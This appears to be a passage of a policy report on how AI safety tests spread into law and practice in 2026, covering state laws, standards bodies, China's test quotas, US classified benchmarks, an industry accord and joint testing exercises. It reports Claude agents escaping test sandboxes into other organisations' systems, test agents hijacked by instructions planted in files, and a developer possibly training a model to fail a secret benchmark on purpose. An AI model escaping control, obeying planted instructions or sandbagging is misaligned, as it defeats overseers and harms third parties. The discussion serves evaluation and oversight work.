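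Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the repeal removed the legal role the old act gave NIST's framework. The old act never bound anyone, but a 2025 count of laws citing NIST would have included it. Critics had called its duties complex and burdensome. Under the new act, developers must document a system's known limits and intended uses. Organisations that use the system must notify people, explain decisions that go against them and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The new act applies from January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

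| Text | Route | What it cites | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | A way to show compliance | The institutes' Network, as a source on risks | Enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Duty to explain | Standards and best practices in general | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Duty to explain | Similar ideas to California's | Takes effect January 2027 |
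| Texas AI law | Safe harbour | NIST's Generative AI Profile, or an alternative | In force |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Reasonable care | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Repealed before it took effect |

The two NIST documents that these laws cite are risk-management guides, not test methods from CAISI, the American institute. The laws therefore provide some evidence that NIST's general guidance has legal influence, but almost none that CAISI's tests do.

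### Could Congress override the states?

The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states, a White House framework in March, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law on its own.

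Congress can preempt state AI laws, and the leading proposal would cover the duties most relevant to testing. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

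Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses in November and that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law in early December. One panellist, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year bar because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

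The rewritten bill would probably help evaluators more than the original, because a federal minimum still lets a state require a named test, and other states could learn from the results. The technology industry's argument for uniformity also has some merit, since a company that had to run slightly different tests for ten states would spend money on paperwork that it could have spent on better tests.

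### The formal route

A voluntary method can also become a formal standard, which a law may then cite. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee for AI standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains how the committee works. Members propose standards that they think the market needs, and each country has one representative body and an equal vote. In August 2024 the committee had 39 participating members and 26 observers, with 31 AI standards published and 35 in preparation. Members typically revise a standard every five years, and most readers have to pay for a copy.

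Safety institutes can't simply join international standards organizations, because other national bodies already represent their countries there. They can advise those national bodies or supply an expert to a working group.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are jointly writing the standards for the AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the Commission formally recognises a standard, a firm that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The standards weren't ready in time, so the EU postponed the rules. According to the law firm Cooley, firms would otherwise have had to show compliance without finished benchmarks. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products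 that already have their own safety laws.

The rules for general-purpose models began on schedule. Independent experts wrote the code of practice for them in about nine months, with several rounds of comments from companies and civil society. A law that depends on formal standards may have to wait for them, while one that accepts a code of practice can start sooner but with less precise instructions.

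### Three ways for institutes to take part

Fort compares three groups of countries that could write AI safety standards and rates each on how quickly it could respond, how widely others would accept its work, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Who writes the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and test methods |
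| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and technical interfaces |

The ratings are Fort's own judgements, but the reasons behind them are plausible. Like-minded governments can agree quickly and have the specialists, though China and poorer countries may reject rules that a group of mostly rich countries wrote. Talks with China could build trust between the two leading AI powers, but they would probably be private and leave out companies, civil society and most other countries. The ISO/IEC committee includes countries such as Brazil and India, but its members mostly lack deep AI expertise and rely on what organisations at home tell them, which gives industry an opening to capture the process. Fort thinks the institutes could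 counter this by advising on behalf of the public.

Since then, governments have moved furthest with the first model. A similar group of countries wrote the Network's joint guide. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share good practice in evaluation, explore coordinated tests and collaborate on technical standards, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). But the Network hasn't agreed on safety thresholds, which Fort gave as an example of what such a group could produce.

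Fort doesn't think governments have to choose one approach. The institutes could write a method quickly and then submit it to the ISO/IEC committee, much as NIST hopes to do with its "zero drafts".

### From a British code to a European standard

A voluntary British code for the cyber security of AI has already become the basis for a European Standard, about 20 months after the government asked for views on it. The science department developed the code with the National Cyber Security Centre and opened the consultation in May 2024. It published the final code, with 13 principles, in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI, the European standards body whose members include companies, governments and researchers. ETSI issued a technical specification based on the code that April. National standards bodies then voted on a revised text, which ETSI announced as a full European Standard in January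 2026.

The standard keeps the British code's structure, and one of its principles covers testing. Developers must test a model or system for security before they release it, and should use independent testers with the right skills. It doesn't specify which attacks testers should try or how many may succeed.

The case is encouraging, but it isn't quite an example of an institute's test becoming a standard. The code came from parts of the British government other than UK AISI, and many of its measures, such as controlling access and keeping records, were long-established security practice, unlike tests for deception or help with biological weapons. The standard also doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, since ETSI didn't write it for that purpose.

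### China's question counts and pass rates

Chinese regulators rely on far more specific tests. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published detailed requirements for the assessment in February 2024, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but a company that wants approval has little reason to ignore it.

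The 2024 text requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Eight of the risks concern political and social content, including incitement to subvert the state, and others include discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
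| Answers to the general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The tests in the last two rows work well together. A company could pass the refusal test by building a model that refuses everything, but that model would fail the test on harmless questions.

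The samples are also large enough to give fairly precise results. A model that gives acceptable answers to 92% of such questions would pass the 1,000-question test about 99 times in 100, and one at 88% would pass about 3 times in 100. But the company writes its own question bank, so it could meet every numerical requirement with easy questions. A 90% pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which might be tolerable for mild bias but not for instructions for a weapon.

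Officials therefore run their own tests. One company told the Financial Times in 2024 that it had failed the first time and wasn't given a clear reason. It asked its peers what to do, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed on its second attempt, months later. This is a single anonymous account, but it suggests that published numbers don't remove officials' discretion. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, which shows that many companies can pass. But the figure doesn't show what the tests achieved without the number of failures, or results on questions the companies had never seen.

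These requirements show that a standard can gain force quickly when companies need official approval. They are precise, but they measure something quite different from what safety institutes mean by safety. They focus on the content a model produces for the public, while the institutes' best-known tests measure abilities such as hacking.

### Speed and legitimacy

The Network published its joint guide about seven months after its December 2025 meeting. The British code took nearly three times as long to become a European Standard, and a typical ISO revision cycle is five years. Developers may release several generations of models in that time. The argument for slower procedures is that they give more people a chance to object. When civil-rights groups complained that NIST's draft left out discrimination, nobody had to accept their point or put it to a vote.

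More participants don't guarantee a fairer result, because large companies can afford to send experts to every meeting and small charities can't. The EU's code was a reasonable compromise. The drafters consulted widely, finished in nine months and left the Commission to decide whether the code was adequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code's safety chapter may indicate the practices that will shape expectations worldwide.

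Christoph (2026) argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that this will depend on cost. If regulators in several countries accept the same set of evaluation documents, a company will probably use that set everywhere. Countries that import AI have the most reason to accept it, while those that want their own AI industry may prefer to build their own testing capacity. The same network effect drew Apollo to Inspect, and it favours whoever publishes a usable format first, even if only a few people wrote it.

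A test's definitions, logs and reporting formats change slowly, so a formal committee can take its time and let more countries vote. Institutes are better placed to revise the test questions and danger thresholds, which need updating much more often. The chairs who wrote the EU's safety chapter proposed reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years may suit the requirement that a test be reproducible, but the test itself may need replacing much sooner, as UK AISI's Zero Energy network did.

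## A national case: unpublished tests and voluntary pledges in the United States in 2026

Lawmakers and buyers can cite the British code or NIST's guides because anyone can read them. In 2026 the US government classified its main test of AI models' hacking abilities, while CAISI, its safety institute, lost two directors and stopped publishing results. These events give some idea of how far a framework can spread when outsiders can't read it, or when the body behind it keeps changing.

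### The May agreements

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the institute since 2024, renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. All five leading American developers had now agreed to voluntary testing by the same institute. CAISI's main concerns were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

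The companies agreed to give CAISI access, not to adopt its methods, so the participation of every large firm is weaker evidence of an emerging standard than it looks. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also made no provision for telling the public about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show what it asked the models to do or how many did badly.

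The institute's position was weak. Congress had never passed a law establishing it, though some members had drafted bills. In April the administration had pushed out the institute's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. He had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job. Chris Fall replaced him. People who know how to test these models have often worked for the companies that make them, so Burns's removal probably made it harder to hire good staff.

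### A classified test of hacking ability

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers that choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

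The White House had first proposed 90 days, and it postponed a signing ceremony in May over worries about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU's code treats as adequate for most risks, so it isn't obviously too short to test one kind of ability. PBS reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the policy but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" the year before.

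The NSA director helps develop the benchmark and has the final say on the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as also letting the director decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. The director must consult other security officials but is not required to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which has only an advisory role in designing the process. The order does not mention CAISI.

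When nobody outside checks a test, an error that changes the result can go unnoticed. Suppose the benchmark has 50 tasks and the threshold is 80%, but a set-up mistake makes five of the tasks impossible. A model that solves 38 of the other 45, or 84%, officially scores 38 out of 50, or 76%, and is not designated. An outsider who could compare results across several models would soon notice that no model ever solves those five tasks. The NSA may well have staff who would notice too, but developers and the public have to take that on trust.

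The Congressional Research Service also warned that the process will miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It added that the order came with no new money, and that gathering sensitive details about the most capable models in government systems makes those systems a more attractive target for spies.

### The framework that outsiders can't read

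In early August a White House official said that the voluntary framework was finished on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month later, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released it. The day before that report, policy advocates had asked the president to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

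Companies outside the talks can't follow a framework they haven't seen, buyers and insurers can't write it into contracts, and evaluators can't compare their own scores with the government's. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a few insiders may learn how the test works. For everyone else there is little or no network effect, so government pressure is the main way the framework could spread.

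That pressure may be strong. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

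This is good evidence that the government can delay a model without a law requiring its approval. It is weaker evidence about the framework, which didn't exist yet. The think tank infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns about the model.

It is also unclear what OpenAI had to do to win approval. If the government was looking for a particular test result, it hasn't published it, so the next developer can't prepare for it, much like the Chinese company that had to guess why it had failed an official test. Companies may still comply, but they would be following officials' demands, which can change from one model to the next, rather than a standard.

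The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that secret criteria let a president favour allies, for example by giving one political party's organisation early access to a powerful model and refusing the other's. It wants disclosure and a right to go to court. It offers no evidence that such favouritism has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the criteria are unpublished.

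### An institute without a permanent head

Fall resigned as CAISI's director after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. In the autumn the centre became CAISSI, and its budget remained $10 million.

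Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. The former officials didn't describe any finding that the White House had changed, but outsiders can't check for such changes if the centre publishes no reports.

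OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that the company was not trying to avoid scrutiny, though it may have preferred a capable voluntary tester to state regulators or a classified process run by the NSA.

Instability can also stop a method from spreading. Adopting one costs money, and evaluators will be slower to spend it if they expect the next director to drop the method. Agencies that were counting on CAISI's help through its agreement with GSA face the same uncertainty. Publication partly protects against this. Other governments could keep using and revising CAISI's draft on benchmark testing even if CAISI closed, though nobody outside the US government could do so with the classified benchmark.

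### Guidance continues after the reports stop

The centre has stopped publishing findings about particular models, but it still contributes to general guidance. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents, which CAISSI helped to write, according to the National Law Review (2026). NIST also released drafts on evaluation methods in August and November. One possible reason for the difference is that general guidance doesn't embarrass any company and gives foreign governments little to exploit, but nobody has officially explained the decision.

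The October practices address a problem that AI developers have already encountered. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* says that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed testing incidents of their own. The agencies call such an event a *control incident*, meaning that an agent took significant actions nobody had told it to take and that these actions breached the operator's rules or security measures.

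If an agent doing a hacking exercise finds a hole in its sandbox and logs in to a stranger's server, that is a control incident. If it did so because an attacker had planted instructions on a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed and the attack as an ordinary cybersecurity problem, not mainly a control incident.

Under the practices, the evaluator should have assumed that the agent would find such holes, and should have run monitors that the agent couldn't tamper with. After the break-in, the evaluator should shut down that agent, pause similar ones, preserve the logs and the model's weights, and warn the server's owner. Before restarting, it should check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. The agencies invite companies to report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, beyond any reports the law requires.

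These steps are concrete enough for an auditor to check. The lawyers who summarised them for the National Law Review expect the steps to become a benchmark of reasonable conduct and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. This is a prediction by people who advise companies on such matters, about practices that were only seven weeks old in early December. The prediction is at least possible, though, because judges and insurers can read the document.

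### Six companies promise to hire auditors

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Each promised four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls
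- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

That wording comes from the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories also said that governments might eventually make the steps law. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. It also notes that some of the companies were already doing some of these things.

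Only four companies had both joined CAISI's testing and signed the accord. Microsoft made a testing agreement in May, and its chief executive attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but weren't among the five companies in the May agreements. Neither arrangement therefore covers the whole field.

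The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The White House published the outcome that evening on one of its X accounts, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
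| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls | When the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | What the standards must contain |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board committee to review compliance | What happens if it finds a failure |

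As quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the statement doesn't name a standard for the auditors to apply. The companies committed to having "minimum internal standards for internal controls". A fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the controls should cover critical areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity", but gives no test or pass mark for either. The September accord also didn't specify a common auditor or a single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

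The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because each company must hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist. An auditor who starts in January could help write the standards and then judge whether the company meets them. If the company writes them alone, the auditor may only confirm that it follows standards it chose for itself. That would still be useful because it would reduce policy–practice decoupling, but it wouldn't show that the standards were good.

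Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells this kind of audit, made a similar objection before the dates were set. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), she points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the pledge by hiring a firm that helped design its controls and asking it to look at very little, just as another could by paying for a thorough examination. Desai has an interest in a rule that favours accredited firms like hers, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

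Private standards may fill this gap. Desai mentions that the American accountants' institute and the insurer behind AIUC-1 jointly offer a common type of security audit combined with technical tests of AI agents, which are repeated every quarter. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards among themselves. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The forum already publishes testing guidance, so it is well placed to supply the auditors' checklist, which would mean that the companies under audit had written the standard.

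### The case for keeping tests secret

There are good reasons not to publish a test of hacking ability. Developers might train their models on the questions, and a task built around an unpatched flaw in, say, power station software would show attackers where to look. Attackers could also use detailed results to work out which model was most worth stealing.

A developer may want a low score on the classified benchmark, because a high one could bring up to 30 days of government access before trusted partners get the model. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to refuse or fail them while leaving its general hacking ability almost untouched. Keeping the tasks secret makes this much harder.

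But the government doesn't need to hide everything. It could publish the kinds of ability it measures, the number of tasks, the computing power and attempts it allows each model, and how a developer can challenge a result. Other evaluators could then copy the approach with their own questions, and experts could object if, for example, the computing limit was too low to show what a model can do. UK AISI disclosed the configuration error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could take it into account, but very few people would be able to notice a similar mistake by the NSA.

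The case for hiding the exact threshold is stronger, because a developer that knew the threshold could aim just below it. The government could still describe it in general terms, as OpenAI does for its own "Critical" level.

### A second pair of eyes

An October memo by Mingyan Liu for the Federation of American Scientists proposes some outside checking that would not require publishing the questions. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would keep the final decision.

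This would probably catch errors like the five impossible tasks. But the centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that criticised the NSA's threshold would be criticising part of an important customer. Other evaluators still couldn't copy the method, because the assessors would work in secret.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. This seems the easiest proposal to accept. A hospital group could find out whether it qualifies for early access to a model that would help it find security holes, and attackers would learn very little from the criteria. Published criteria would also make favouritism easier to spot.

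The Federation of American Scientists published a separate memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the day before the companies signed their accord. In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies then couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor, a known risk in other kinds of auditing. The proposal addresses much of Desai's complaint about qualifications and conflicts of interest. But the companies with the most to hide might not opt in unless customers or insurers insisted, and the clearinghouse would still need to decide what makes a good audit.

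### What one country's case can show

The GPT-5.6 case shows that a government can get a developer to change a release without publishing its criteria. It can't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, which can use export controls against them and is also a large customer. If a small country used a secret test, companies might launch there late or not at all.

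The causes also can't be separated in the US case, because within a few months the government classified its benchmark, the institute lost its directors, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and the administration fought Anthropic in court. If CAISI's methods fail to spread, money or politics may be more to blame than secrecy. Britain's institute has kept publishing but also has far more money, so comparing the two countries won't isolate the effect of secrecy either.

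A comparison within the United States would be more informative. In 2026, the government produced an unpublished framework in August and published ten incident practices in October. Both are voluntary, and the NSA contributed to both. Over the next year or two, researchers could check whether the October practices appear in the six companies' minimum standards, in auditors' reports and in insurers' questionnaires. They can't do this for the August framework, so they will see its influence only when a company or an official mentions it.

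## Experiments on the tests: do results agree, and do they predict behaviour?

Publishing a test lets outsiders repeat it, but that helps a buyer or regulator only if they get roughly the same result and the result still holds when people use the system for real work. The Network's members have tested the same models together three times to see whether their results agree. The evidence on whether results predict behaviour in real use is more scattered, and much of it comes from research on the tests themselves.

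### Three joint exercises

The US, the UK and Singapore ran the first exercise. Nine members took part in the other two (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK), but the US isn't listed for either.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four unnamed models, acting as agents |
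| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test | Harmful requests of five kinds, including attempts to bypass safeguards | Fraud and leaks of private information; hacking challenges |
| Languages | English, plus one test in 14 languages | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that institutes got different results from the same model in the first exercise. All three gave it the same maths problems with eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore got a score of 89.9% and the US 96.4%, so Singapore counted nearly three times as many wrong answers. The teams exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much reasoning it allowed. Singapore's corrected score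 was 96.2%.

The three teams got different scores on the reading test because they gave the model different amounts of help. Britain gave it basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four examples, and it scored 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time improving the prompt, and the model scored 82.7. All three methods are reasonable and nobody had made a mistake, so debugging couldn't close the gap. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the US and failed in Britain and Singapore.

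*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second exercise, in which the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had people check the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite. A marker who looks for an English-style "I can't help with that" could misjudge both kinds of answer.

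### Markers, tools and prompts

In the third exercise, two agents attempted 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless errands in which a file contained planted instructions, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human markers judged the larger agent to have acted safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23%.

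Two other AI models marked the same runs. One model's marks differed from the human markers' on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's differed on 23–41%. The AI marks were usually more lenient, and the models classified an order to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

Leniency on this scale can change a result. Suppose people would pass an agent on 46% of tasks, and an AI marker wrongly passes 30% of the failures and wrongly fails 5% of the passes. The marker would disagree with people on 18.5% of tasks, near the low end of what the institutes found, yet the pass rate would rise to about 60%. Two evaluators could run identical tests and differ by 14 points because one used people and the other used a cheaper AI marker.

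For the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two models on 119 challenges from two public collections, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions made no significant difference this time. Removing one of the agents' programming tools didn't either, because they usually found another way to run the same code. The choice of collection mattered far more. One model solved 67.5% of the challenges in the first collection and 10.5% in the second. Knowing that a model was tested for hacking is therefore of little use unless the evaluator names the test.

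Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, lowered Model E's scores but not Model F's. The closing advice mistakenly names Model F as the affected model, but the main analysis identifies Model E, and the published charts show its scores falling.

Faulty set-ups were a larger worry. Seah and colleagues found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one challenge the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults, so the scores may partly measure how well a model copes with a badly built test.

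### How much computing to allow

In July 2025, the institutes also doubled the agents' budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt, but results barely improved. They advised evaluators to set the limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping, and warned that this point might be higher for stronger models.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests that the institute ran with the security company Irregular. Models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. They solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

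In these tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The institute gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would report about 17.5%. If the danger threshold were 20%, this evaluator would clear a model that an evaluator who continued to 50 million tokens would flag.

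UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, extended the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. The budget also changed the institute's estimate of a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The strongest models' horizon on hacking tasks, at an 80% chance of success, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend in time horizons over the past year also looked about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

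More computing doesn't help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The institute thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program.

The institute's average cost at 50 million tokens was about $10 per attempt, so 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000 per model. A government or a large developer can easily afford this, but a small evaluator with many models to test may not be able to. The institute is trying to estimate results at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones. In the meantime, it wants evaluators to report a curve of success rate against token budget instead of a single score, so that readers can see whether the success rate was still rising when the test stopped.

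### Good scores on bad tests

If every evaluator used the same prompt, marker and budget, they would probably get similar scores, but those scores could still be misleading. Canada's institute, which handled the Farsi tests in the third exercise, found that planted instructions were less likely to hijack the agents in Farsi than in English. It thinks the agents had trouble following the Farsi instructions and using the translated tools. If so, they passed because they were less competent in Farsi, and the institute expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

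Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound agent test. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested (*task validity*), and the scoring should count a run as successful only if the agent completed the task (*outcome validity*). They examined ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and gaps in how results were reported in all ten.

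One of these benchmarks, τ-bench, simulates customer service for an airline. Some customers make impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and refuse. But an agent that sent only empty replies passed 38% of the tasks, beating an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Another benchmark, KernelBench, overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points because it checked the code on too narrow a range of inputs.

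Most of these tests measure usefulness, but tests of dangerous abilities have much the same parts. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark then still in development, and removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. The work dates from mid-2025, so maintainers may have fixed some of the faults since. Four of its authors came from UK AISI, which makes the institute less likely to repeat those faults.

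Some of the remedies take little effort. An evaluator can run a known solution to confirm that each task is solvable, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, or run an agent that does nothing and check its score. These are good items for a checklist because they are easy to forget and an outsider can repeat them.

### Doing it again

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on another, even when the task itself is sound. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fuller version of the Princeton work behind the objections to NIST's draft. The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 τ-bench tasks. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

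Besides running each task five times, the team reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. To measure consistency, they took the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, p, and calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

and then averaged the result over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five give only 0.36.

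As in the earlier results, reliability lagged behind accuracy. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed. Newer models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, and they broke fewer rules.

The importance of an agent's average success rate depends on how people will use the agent. Suppose it succeeds at a task in 80% of attempts, independently each time. The chance that it succeeds five times in a row is 33%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in five attempts is over 99.9%. The 33% is the relevant figure for a company that wants refunds handled correctly, while the 99.9% is relevant to someone worried about hacking, since an attacker can usually try again.

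The study covers only two benchmarks with one agent set-up for each, and an AI model judged whether the agents had broken the rules. It is still better evidence about real use than a single score, because the team varied things that also vary in real use.

### Questions that models know, and questions that are too easy

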